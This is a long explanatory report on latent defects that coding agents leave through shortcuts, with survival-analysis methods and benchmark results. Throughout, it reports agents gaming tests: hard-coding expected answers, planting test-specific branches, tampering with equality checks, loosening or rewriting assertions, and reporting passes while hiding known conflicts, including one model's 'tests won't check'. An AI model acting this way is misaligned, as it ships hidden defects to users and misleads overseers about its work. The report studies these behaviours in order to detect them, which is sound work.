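# Latent defects from coding agents' shortcuts, and how long they take to surface

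## What a latent defect is and when a task counts as finished

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Like a human programmer, it can hand over work that looks complete but contains a fault. The fault is a latent defect if nobody responsible for the code knows of it when they accept the work. Such defects matter in practice because so much code is now machine-written. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites Google's report that generative AI produces 75% of its new code, though that figure covers all generative tools, not only agents, and Google sells such tools.

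*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of the faults that AI assistants leave in public code, describes a small example from librealsense, Intel's open-source library for its depth cameras. While tidying a script that measures camera frame rates, GitHub Copilot replaced the number of seconds in a fixed pause with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`. This is ordinary good practice, but Copilot never defined the constant, and Python stops with an error when it reaches an undefined name. The line stayed in the repository for over three weeks, until a maintainer defined the constant and set the pause to three seconds.

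### From commit to repair

A repository stores a project's code and its history, which is made up of commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, reproduces the steps for contributing to librealsense. Contributors commit changes to their own copy, then open a pull request, which proposes those changes for the project's shared development code. Other people may review the pull request by reading it, commenting and asking for corrections. If a maintainer accepts it, they merge the changes into the shared code.

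A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results. Continuous integration, or CI, runs the suite automatically, on each proposed change or on a schedule. In *Fps permutations test*, a GitHub pull request for another frame-rate test in librealsense, a reviewer asked the author to start the nightly CI run by hand and confirm that the test passed on every supported operating system. A run like that would probably have exposed the undefined constant, provided it reached the line containing the constant.

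Six events make up the life of a defect that someone eventually finds and fixes.

| Event | What happens | In librealsense |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A commit puts the fault into the code | Copilot swaps the number for an undefined constant |
| Acceptance | Someone responsible takes the work as done | The change enters the shared code |
| First failure | The faulty code runs and something goes wrong | The script reaches the line and stops |
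| Recognition | Someone realises that the code is at fault | A maintainer sees that a constant is missing |
| Tracing | Someone links the fault to the commit that introduced it | Liu and colleagues match it to Copilot's commit |
| Repair | A later commit removes the fault | The maintainer defines the constant |

Discovery lag is the time from acceptance to recognition. Git records when a defect was introduced and when it was repaired, but not when somebody noticed it, so the three weeks in librealsense are an upper limit on the lag. The repair message mentions a weekly CI run. The script may have failed on its first scheduled run and stayed broken until someone had time to fix it, or it may not have run until the third week.

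The order of the events can also vary. A reader can recognise a fault before it has caused a failure, and a maintainer can repair one without caring which commit introduced it. In the web-scraping project firecrawl, Liu and colleagues found that an agent called Devin had passed a variable, `cache`, that did not exist in that function. The maintainer removed it 42 days later, but the commit's title describes a clash between field names, so it is unclear when anyone recognised the fault.

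The firecrawl case also shows why engineers separate a fault from a failure. A fault is an error in the code, and a failure is what goes wrong when the code runs. Python looks for `cache` only when it reaches that line, so the program worked for anyone who never called the function. Some faults take much longer to cause a failure. In December 2024, while working on a search tool, Devin added a web request with no time limit. The request does no harm until the remote server fails to answer, and then the program may hang indefinitely. The line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest revision.

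A failure can also pass unnoticed. Claude Code wrote a block for the archiving program ArchiveBox that catches every error while loading a data file and does nothing about it. A damaged file would then produce missing data and no message. (In that case the fix came within hours.)

"Finished" can therefore mean several things. An agent's run is over when it stops and submits. A benchmark counts a task as solved when its tests pass, and a project usually counts it as done at the merge, which Xia and Miller treat as only the start of a contribution's life. A task can meet one of these standards without meeting the others or giving the user what they asked for. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the web browser qutebrowser that the benchmark scored as solved although the model, Qwen3.8, had left the command suggestions it was building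 switched off by default. The benchmark does not run the test that would have caught this. Acceptance is the useful point from which to measure how long a defect takes to surface, because most people stop looking after it.

Discovery lag does not measure how many defects there are. One team may merge fifty latent defects a month and find each within a day, while another merges two a month and finds each after a year.

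### Shortcuts, mistakes and bad instructions

An agent takes a shortcut when it has information that its code departs from the task but goes ahead because the check will pass anyway. This definition is narrower and more useful than one that includes every wrong patch that happens to pass its tests. Copilot's undefined constant seems to be an honest mistake rather than a shortcut, because leaving the constant undefined did not help pass any check that the original number would have failed. However, a commit does not record the reasoning that could confirm this.

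Wang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real repository tasks, and read what the models wrote while working. In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program called flipt reject invalid cache settings. It wrote a method to validate them and stated that the configuration loader would call it. But the loader validates only the top-level sections, so the method never runs and the bad settings get through. The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false statements of this sort. They then replayed the runs up to just before submission and told the agent the correct fact, and in 89% of cases it repaired the linked defect. This is good evidence that the false belief produced the defect, but weaker evidence about motive, since an agent that had knowingly taken a shortcut might also fix the defect once someone pointed it out.

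In a contrasting case from the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was adding a missing array method for qutebrowser. Its version made the method itself turn up whenever a script looped over an array's contents. The model kept the flawed line because, in its words, "tests won't check". The patch passed. A correct patch would have produced the same result, but the model's reasoning shows that this one was a shortcut.

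Two other situations resemble shortcuts but need separate treatment: disclosed compromises, where the agent departs from the task and says so, and bad instructions, where the request cannot be met. Ozer and Nti (2026) produced both in an experiment reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker had to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that a task was accepted once all its tests passed.

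Kimi K3 wrote its code to fit the bad test in 83 of 120 runs, and in 70 of those it explained the conflict clearly and asked the team to correct the test. Ozer and Nti call this disclosed cheating. It is still a shortcut, but it leaves no latent defect if someone reads the model's explanation.

The instruction is also partly to blame. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the term "conflicted tasks" for requests whose specification and tests cannot both hold, and describes a method that proves the conflict with Lean, a proof-checking language, before any agent starts work. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority, cheating fell to zero in all 280 runs, across seven models. They describe the change as one sentence, but it was two, and it also told the agent to leave the test failing, explain the conflict in the report, and regard such a report as an acceptable outcome. The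 result shows that agents follow an explicit rule for this situation, and it supports the view that many had given "all tests pass" priority over the specification. It does less to excuse the agents that didn't mention the conflict, because an agent can report a conflict even when it is unsure which instruction takes priority.

Four awkward cases put some pressure on these definitions.

An agent might write a stub (a function that returns a placeholder), mark it with a clear TODO comment and mention it in the pull request. If the maintainer merges it anyway, the stub is unfinished work but not a latent defect, because the person responsible knows about it. If the comment is instead buried 900 lines into a long change and the agent's report calls the feature complete, the stub is both a shortcut and a latent defect.

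An agent that hard-codes a tax rate because the user asked for it has not taken a shortcut. The program will be wrong when the rate changes, but that fault was not present at acceptance. Whether the user made a poor design choice is a separate issue.

A bug is a latent defect even if no test could have caught it, such as one that depends on a coincidence of timing nobody can reproduce. The definition doesn't require that anyone was to blame for the bug or could have found it. However, the bug doesn't count as a shortcut unless there is a sign that the agent knew about it.

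In the last case, an agent leaves a test failing and reports this plainly, but the maintainer merges the change without opening the report. Although the agent took no shortcut and hid nothing, nobody responsible knows about the failure, so the defect is latent and the discovery lag has begun. In the experiment above, two Claude models never cheated and reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 runs. This is the behaviour one would want, but it does very little for a team that does not read reports.

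### Telling gaming from inability

In Ozer and Nti's binary search task, Gemini 3.6 Flash added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact list in the bad test. It kept a correct algorithm for every other input and reported that all tests passed. A programmer might write the same line because they took the bad test for a genuine exception to the rule, or as a debugging aid they forgot to delete, so a reader can't tell from the code alone why the line is there.

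The two explanations can also both be true, with gaming following inability. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that models typically begin with an honest attempt and, if it stalls, start searching the repository's history, which may contain a finished solution. Inability takes several forms. *Failure as a Process* (2026) sorts the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs into false beliefs, missing competence and obstacles in the environment, and concludes that agents more often misuse information they have than lack the skill.

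The agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it cheated knowingly. Ozer and Nti used two AI judges to assess the reasoning in 467 cheating runs across five models. In 454 runs, both judges found that the reasoning recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In 163, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. However, some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and written reasoning may not match what the model computed. A false belief in the reasoning also proves little, because Wang and colleagues found at least one in 96.7% of the successful runs.

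An agent cannot disclose a fault it has not noticed, so an omission from its final report is weak evidence unless its reasoning shows that it knew about the fault. In 159 of the 467 runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but its report omitted the conflict or misrepresented the code. The statement "All tests pass" was literally true in such cases.

Researchers can also give an agent a task it cannot pass honestly and see what it does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the specification, for instance by changing a correct expected count from 2 to 3. An agent can pass such a task only by taking a shortcut, and lack of skill cannot explain a pass. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these repository tasks, and 9% when it had the option to stop and flag the problem for a human. Among the newer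 models in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the rate ranged from zero for the two Claude models to 120 out of 120 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These tests measure a model's tendency to game a task that contains a deliberately planted contradiction. The results can make gaming a more or less likely explanation for a given model's code, but they cannot establish whether a particular line in a real project is an example of it. Often only the code and a commit message remain, and the reason the model wrote the line is unknown.

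### Events, censoring and hazard ratios

Studies that measure how long something takes to happen end before it has happened to every subject. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics used heavily in medicine, deals with this problem. For example, the subjects could be five lines of code, and the event for each could be a later commit that changes or deletes it.

| Line | Days watched after merge | Outcome |
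|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Changed |
| B | 30 | Unchanged when the study ended |
| C | 60 | Changed |
| D | 180 | Unchanged when the study ended |
| E | 180 | Unchanged when the study ended |

Lines B, D and E are censored, meaning their event had not happened when observation ended but may still happen later. Counting B as a survivor gives 60% survival at 180 days, and excluding it gives 50%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes B only for the time it was under observation. On day 10, five lines are under observation and four survive. On day 60, three are under observation and two survive. Estimated survival at 180 days is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%.

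A hazard is the rate at which an event happens to subjects that have not yet had it, and a hazard ratio (HR) is one group's hazard divided by another's. If commits in a given week change 2% of the previously untouched agent lines and 1% of the previously untouched human lines, the ratio for that week is 2. Xia and Miller compared agent and human lines across 182 repositories and estimated an HR of 1.11 for changes of any kind, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The interval includes 1, so the data do not establish a difference. For corrective changes, which fix something, the HR was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12.

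The raw percentages differ in the opposite direction. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines had survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were younger on average, so many had had less time for anything to happen to them. The hazard model accounts for this and also compares lines within the same repository.

Latent defects are harder to study than lines of code because no complete list of them exists. Git lists every merged line, so researchers can tell exactly which lines have not yet had the event being measured. A defect still hidden when the study ends is missing from the data altogether, rather than recorded as a censored case. An average over the defects that people have found therefore leaves out the slowest to surface and understates the lag. The error is largest for recent code, because a defect merged in April and found by the end of May cannot show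 a lag longer than two months.

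## Special-cased code that works only where it is checked

Special-casing means writing code that recognises a test's inputs instead of solving the general problem. Programmers call it hard-coding when the code contains the expected answers. The code passes the tests because the agent built it around them, so a pass is very weak evidence that it works on any other input.

### A pricing function that recognises its tests

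Suppose a shop sells cable clips at $4 each, with 10% off the whole order for 50 clips or more and 20% off for 200 or more. The owner asks a coding agent for a function that takes a quantity and returns the total. The project has three tests, all visible to the agent: 10 clips should cost $40, 50 should cost $180 and 200 should cost $640. An agent could submit this:

```python
def order_total(quantity):
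    if quantity == 50:
        return 180.00
    if quantity == 200:
        return 640.00
    return quantity * 4.00
```

All three tests pass, although the function contains no discount rule. Two of the answers are copied from the tests, and the third is right because an order of 10 earns no discount.

| Clips ordered | Correct total | Total from this code | Visible test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 | $40 | Yes |
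| 30 | $120 | $120 | No |
| 50 | $180 | $180 | Yes |
| 120 | $432 | $480 | No |
| 200 | $640 | $640 | Yes |
| 250 | $800 | $1,000 | No |

In its first week the shop takes orders for 12, 30 and 50 clips and charges the correct amount each time. Then a customer orders 120, and the function returns $480 instead of $432. The program doesn't crash or log an error. The figure also looks right, because 120 clips cost $480 at the list price, and a bookkeeper who multiplies quantity by unit price will get the same number. The shop learns of the fault only when somebody remembers the discount.

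The function's last line causes the wrong number. If the agent had stored a third answer, for 10 clips, and left that line out, Python would have returned `None` for the order of 12, and the program would have stopped when it tried to add a delivery charge. The owner would have heard about it on the first day. A sensible fallback makes special-cased code correct more often, which also makes the fault harder to notice. If the fallback undercharged people, the fault would be harder still to notice, because few customers would complain.

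### Forms of special-casing

The simplest special-cased code returns stored answers, as `order_total` does for 50 and 200 clips. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) report that Claude Code did this on three problems that had an honest solution in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of contest-style programming problems. Each time it stored answers for only a few of the tests, and at least two of the programs still failed tests that the agent could see. Code that fails visible tests doesn't get past acceptance, so it never becomes a latent defect.

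Other code has a general method but adds a branch for specific inputs, like Gemini 3.6 Flash's binary search with its one planted answer. The branch can check for an exact value, a name, or anything else that distinguishes the test from ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. GPT-4.1 wrote code that, if the caller asks for something named `other_method`, the name used in the test, supplies a method that returns the text "different_string". A user whose library contained an `other_method` would get that text too.

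An agent can also write code that opens the test file while running and returns the answer listed there. EvilGenie makes this easy by leaving a file of test cases in the agent's folder. These defects probably surface quickly, because the file is usually missing in real use and the code fails on its first call. They take longer to surface if the agent adds a fallback for inputs the file doesn't list.

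To pass a test suite that contradicts itself, code has to keep a record of what has already happened, because a function of the input alone can't return two different results for the same input. In a task on Django, a framework for building websites, a test expected different results from identical database settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that went up whenever the code received the test's four option values, and the code returned a different database name on the second call. In another Django task, OpenAI's o3 wrote code that set a hidden flag on certain database fields when a program compared them for order, and the flag changed the result of later equality checks. A program that sorted its fields could then treat two different fields as the same one.

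Zhong and colleagues put this record-keeping in one category and code that tampers with comparisons in another. GPT-5 tampered with comparisons to satisfy two contradictory tests, wrapping an error code in a class that counts as equal to any string. An application that checked for several error codes in turn would always match the first. The class doesn't check for anything specific to the tests, so it isn't special-casing in the strict sense, but it could do far more damage than Sonnet's counter, which changes the result only for someone with the test's exact settings.

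### When a special case is legitimate

Real rules have exceptions, and code has to include them. If one customer has a contract price of $3 a clip, a branch for that customer is correct, and a comment citing the contract explains why it is there. A cache also returns stored answers, but the program's general calculation produced them and can produce them again, so deleting an up-to-date cache makes the program slower without changing what it returns. By contrast, deleting the two branches in `order_total` would make two tests fail, because nothing else in the function works out a discount.

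Some cases are harder to classify. On one EvilGenie problem, Claude's program computed the right number, compared it with values from the tests, and printed it with the arbitrary number of decimal places required by each test. Gabor and colleagues do not count this as reward hacking, their term for gaming the tests, because the program bypassed only the formatting. Another problem has several valid answers, but the tests accept just one and no rule determines which. An agent can hardly pass it without storing the expected answers, and a user might not object to the result.

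A special case can be illegitimate even when the agent gives a reason for it. Zhong and colleagues describe a task to make Django's MySQL code use the settings `database` and `password` instead of the outdated `db` and `passwd`. They had altered a test to require the outdated value when a user supplied both the old and new settings. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. Continuing to support an old name is a normal exception, but giving it priority over the new one defeats the purpose of the task. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

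### ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie

In October 2025, Zhong and colleagues published ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks cannot be passed honestly. Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so no ordinary solution can pass both. The benchmark has 349 tasks from real Python repositories and 103 hard contest problems. For the repository tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with either the known correct patch or an empty patch.

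The experiment covered eight models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting repository tasks and 76% of the one-off repository tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

These rates cover every kind of shortcut, not just special-casing. On the conflicting repository tasks, more than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came mainly from editing the tests. OpenAI's models mostly special-cased on the one-off versions, so GPT-5's 76% is the closest figure here to a special-casing rate. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the special-casing. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, because an agent can't recognise inputs it has never seen, but it also made the agents worse at the original tasks, which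 can be solved without cheating.

A May 2026 version of EvilGenie mostly uses problems that an agent can solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard contest problems and gave the agent ten minutes with a problem statement, an empty solution file, a file of test cases and a script to run them. They held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They suspected a shortcut when a program passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. AI judges also read the solutions, and a person reviewed the suspected cases.

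Nine of the problems turned out to have unintentionally faulty tests, which either rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Hard-coding rates differed greatly between the two groups.

| Agent and model | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

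The right-hand column covers only nine problems, and the agents hard-coded four, three and two of them, so the differences between agents there mean little. The gap between the columns is much less likely to be due to chance. Across all three agents, hard-coding appeared in 9 of 27 runs with faulty tests and 4 of 435 runs with sound ones.

Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler common set-up. They found no clear trend in shortcuts over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the test problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the shortcuts may have moved to harder tasks.

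Newer models still show this behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of suppressing it, using 103 transcripts of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B working on ImpossibleBench's contest problems. Forty-two of the transcripts ended in a successful hack, but that proportion may not match the model's usual rate.

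### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with most major models. The recent cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 contain evidence about gaming in general, but it is hard to extract a figure for special-casing from that evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's own past coding tasks. OpenAI had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn for every conversation, then ran an automated monitor over the results. The monitor raised lower-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Reward hacking was among the categories that fell, but the percentages cover all kinds of misbehaviour, including overclaiming.

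The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it is doing. In a separate test, Sol gave misleading reports on coding work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI picked those tasks to provoke dishonesty and warns that the rates won't match ordinary use.

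Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an automated review of roughly 1.5 million training episodes. Anthropic observed some instances where the model edited or deleted tests to pass, or tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task. Special-casing would often fit the second description. The company gives no rate for either behaviour, and the rates in the finished model may differ from those in training.

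*Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card, gives hacking rates for another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, the model hacked 37.5% of the time with no special instruction and 20.0% of the time when the prompt told it not to. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5% of the time under the same two conditions. These rates do not separate special-casing from other hacks.

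Older figures are lower because they come from different tasks. Gabor and colleagues quote Anthropic's results on a private set of coding problems susceptible to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered an automated classifier 14% of the time, while both rates were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. They note that Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. Published rates can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the numbers for impossible tasks in its May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

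### From benchmark rates to ordinary work

GPT-5's rate of special-casing ranged from 0.7% to 76% in the experiments above, and none of these figures is its rate in practice. Impossible tasks show what a model does when it is stuck, but in ordinary work it can often write correct code. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on its own tasks, according to Gabor and colleagues. This may be a better guide to everyday work than 76%, though METR's tasks are also tests rather than customers' projects.

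The EvilGenie results suggest that the everyday rate of special-casing depends on the quality of the tests. Only 6% of the runs had faulty tests, but those runs produced 9 of the 13 hard-coded programs. Special-casing is therefore likely to be more common in a project whose tests are often out of date, or stricter than its specification, than in a well-maintained project using the same agent.

However, ImpossibleBench could well understate how often agents cheat when a developer asks them to make contradictory tests pass and says nothing else. Its main results come from runs in which strict instructions told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed. With looser wording, closer to what a busy developer might type, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks rose from 54% to 66%. On the conflicting contest problems, its rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt.

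How often an agent takes shortcuts also doesn't show how often its code is defective. Sonnet 3.7's counter is a shortcut, but hardly any Django user would trigger it, and the code may work for everyone else. `order_total` has only two special branches, but it gets every discounted order wrong except the two in the tests. The harm depends mostly on what the general part of the code leaves out, which a pass on an impossible task doesn't measure.

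Held-out tests can expose special-cased code, but they miss shortcuts that also work on the held-out cases. Claude Code often wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that searches small inputs properly but returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. They classed 20.7% of its attempts on the soundly tested problems this way. They do not count these programs as reward hacking, because such a program might be an honest best effort. Most failed the visible tests, but six passed, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. The researchers chose the held-out cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so any bias in the visible cases was probably present in the held-out cases too.

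The method also produces false alarms. Of 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, four were honest attempts. Three of those were too slow, and one missed an unusual case. In the shop's case, held-out tests for 20 and 35 clips would both pass, and only a test in the discount range, at a quantity other than 50 or 200, would expose the missing rule.

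## Weakened tests and tests that check nothing

An agent whose code fails a test can fit the code to the test, as in the shop's `order_total`, or change the test. An automated test normally runs some code and then checks whether the result is right. This check, called the test oracle, is usually an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if a stated condition is false. If someone removes the assertion or makes it too easy to satisfy, the test still runs and shows up as a pass.

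Suppose the owner of the cable-clip shop adds a test for an order of 120 clips, which should cost $432. The special-cased function returns $480, so the test fails. The agent ought to write the missing discount rule, but it could loosen the assertion instead:

```python
# Before
assert order_total(120) == 432.00

# After
assert order_total(120) > 0
```

The test now passes and customers still pay too much. So far the damage is the same as from special-casing. Suppose a programmer later notices the missing discount and writes a correct rule. A year after that, a colleague types 0.09 instead of 0.90 while tidying the function, and an order of 120 clips now costs $43.20. The loosened assertion still passes, whereas the original would have failed on the next test run.

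Special-cased code leaves the tests unchanged, so they still catch other people's mistakes in the cases they cover. A loosened test hides the current defect and also lets through defects that people add later, including people who have never used an agent. Those defects will probably take longer to surface too.

### Five ways to lose a check

Loosening a test is one of five changes that leave a project less protected than its test results suggest. Any of them could be made to the 120-clip test.

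| Case | The test afterwards | What can still make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or skipped test | Gone, or marked "skip" | Nothing |
| Loosened assertion | `assert order_total(120) > 0` | A crash, or a total of zero or less |
| Rewritten expected value | `assert order_total(120) == 480.00` | A crash, or any total except $480, including the right one |
| Mock of the part under test | A stand-in for `order_total` returns 432 | Nothing in the pricing code |
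| New test with no real assertion | `order_total(120)` | Only a crash |

The rewritten expected value may be the most harmful of these, because whoever later fixes the discount will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

A mock stands in for something the code depends on, such as a payment service, so the shop can test its checkout without charging a card. The test is useful as long as the mock behaves like the real service. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that a mock can stop matching the real code as that code changes. Mocking `order_total` itself is worse, because the test then only compares the 432 typed into the mock with the 432 typed in as the expected result.

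A new test without an assertion makes a change look better tested than it is, though it doesn't remove any existing protection. It also raises coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, because a line counts as covered even if no test checks its result.

### When the test should change

If the shop ends its discount on orders below 200 clips, $480 becomes the right price for 120 clips and the old assertion is out of date. The agent should then make the same edit that was a shortcut before. The changed line is identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know what the owner asked for to tell them apart. Deleting a test is also routine when the code it tested no longer exists.

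Sometimes the fault is failing to update the tests. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) presents a benchmark of how well agents update a project's tests after its code changes. If the shop raises the discount threshold from 50 clips to 100, a test that expects 50 clips to cost $180 breaks. A test that expects 49 clips to cost $196 still passes, but it is stale because 49 is no longer the largest order at full price. A test for 100 clips, the new threshold, is missing.

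In the benchmark, agents ran the tests, saw what failed and fixed it. This deals with broken tests but gives an agent no reason to look for stale or missing ones. An agent can therefore leave a project with weaker tests without editing any of them or taking a shortcut.

### Measuring how much a test catches

Mutation testing measures the strength of a test by planting small faults in the code and counting how many the test catches. Programmers call the faulty versions mutants, and say that a test kills a mutant if it fails when run against it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number tried. Here is the shop's function with the correct discount rule:

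```python
def order_total(quantity):
    total = quantity * 4.00
    if quantity >= 200:
        return total * 0.80
    if quantity >= 50:
        return total * 0.90
    return total
```

Five mutants are enough to separate the two versions of the assertion.

| Planted fault | Total for 120 clips | `== 432.00` | `> 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `* 4.00` becomes `/ 4.00` | $27 | Killed | Missed |
| `4.00` becomes `5.00` | $540 | Killed | Missed |
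| `>= 50` becomes `< 50` | $480 | Killed | Missed |
| `0.90` becomes `0` | $0 | Killed | Killed |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | $432 | Missed | Missed |

The original assertion catches 80% of the mutants and the loosened one catches 20%. The last mutant survives both because it changes the price only for an order of exactly 50 clips.

Mutation testing treats the current code as correct and measures how well the tests detect changes to it, so a high mutation score doesn't mean the tests are right. If the code never applies a discount and the test expects the undiscounted $480, the test will kill many mutants, but it will also fail if someone fixes the bug.

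The score is only a relative measure, so a score of 50% does not mean that a test suite would catch half of a project's real bugs. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) cites earlier research in which scores correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults when suites were the same size. The paper still treats the score as useful for ranking suites.

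### What agents put in their tests

The largest count of assertions in agents' test code comes from *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026), which covers 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 GitHub projects. The study combined all the changes to each test file within a pull request into one patch, giving 86,156 patches. A program then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing frameworks and sorted the patches into eight categories.

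Five categories count as weak: no assertion, a check that something exists, a bare true-or-false check, a check that a mock received a call, and a comparison with a saved snapshot. The three strong categories are comparisons of values; checks of errors, contents or types; and combinations of these. Of the patches, 80.2% had a weak signal or none.

The share of the agents' tests that check nothing may be lower than four-fifths, because the program examined only added lines. If an agent renamed a variable in a file full of good assertions, the patch counted as having none. New files give a more accurate measure, since the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with strong signals ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also produced 65% of the pull requests, which lowers the overall figure.

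The categories are also a poor fit for the five cases above. The loosened `> 0` and the wrong `== 480.00` would probably both count as strong, because each compares a value. A line such as `assert is_prime(7)` counts as weak, although it is a complete check. The program also misses implicit oracles, such as a test meant only to fail if the code crashes or runs too long.

Weak tests don't seem to prevent acceptance. Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose test patches were all weak, compared with 59.7% of those that combined several strong checks. The pull requests with strong checks were larger and went to more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for such differences, pull requests with the strongest tests were more likely to be merged.

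Hora and Robbes examined 1.25 million commits made in 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. The gap was smaller when they compared agents with other authors in the same projects. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median rates were 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, a negligible effect. In projects with at least 50, the median rates were 36% and 28%, a small effect.

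Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names that contain words like "mock", "stub" or "fake". This finds mocks reliably (94 of 100 commits they checked by hand were correct) but doesn't show what each one replaces. A mock of a payment service and a mock of `order_total` count the same, so the study is evidence that agents mock somewhat more often, but not that their mocks hide defects.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tests run the agents' code. Of the initial 4,882 pull requests, 213 merged ones in Java and 1,664 in Python could be built and run. With the agents' own test changes removed, the existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

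Among the pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' own tests raised coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In most of the Python cases with no gain, the agent added new tests, but they ran other code. Error handling was covered least, and 81% of the lines that agents added to Python's error-catching blocks were not run by any test. Those lines run only when an error occurs, so a fault in them can stay hidden until then.

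These coverage figures have no human comparison, so they don't show that agents test less well than people. The pull requests also come from AIDev, the public collection that Banik and colleagues used, and its agents date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Comparisons with human authors

The studies that include people are much less alarming. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev and found test changes in 42.9% of agent pull requests and 40.0% of human ones. It also counted test smells, which are signs of poor test design, such as a group of assertions that doesn't show which one failed. The differences between agents and people were negligible.

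Agents modified and deleted existing tests less often than people did. In a sample that the researchers read by hand, people modified existing tests alongside the code in 43.5% of the pull requests and deleted some in 4.8%, compared with 20.6% and 0.9% for agents. This is some evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete tests that get in their way. The lower modification rate also fits the benchmark result on stale tests, since an agent that rarely revisits old tests will leave more of them out of date.

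In October 2026 the same group published *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), a larger study limited to Java. It compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones, all merged into the same 391 projects. Across all projects combined, agent-supported and human pull requests changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within a typical project, however, the rates were 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for people, after adjusting for the size of the change. This difference does not appear in the combined figures because agents do more of their work in projects that test less. The earlier AIDev comparison also found similar rates, but it did not separate projects, so there may be a difference there too.

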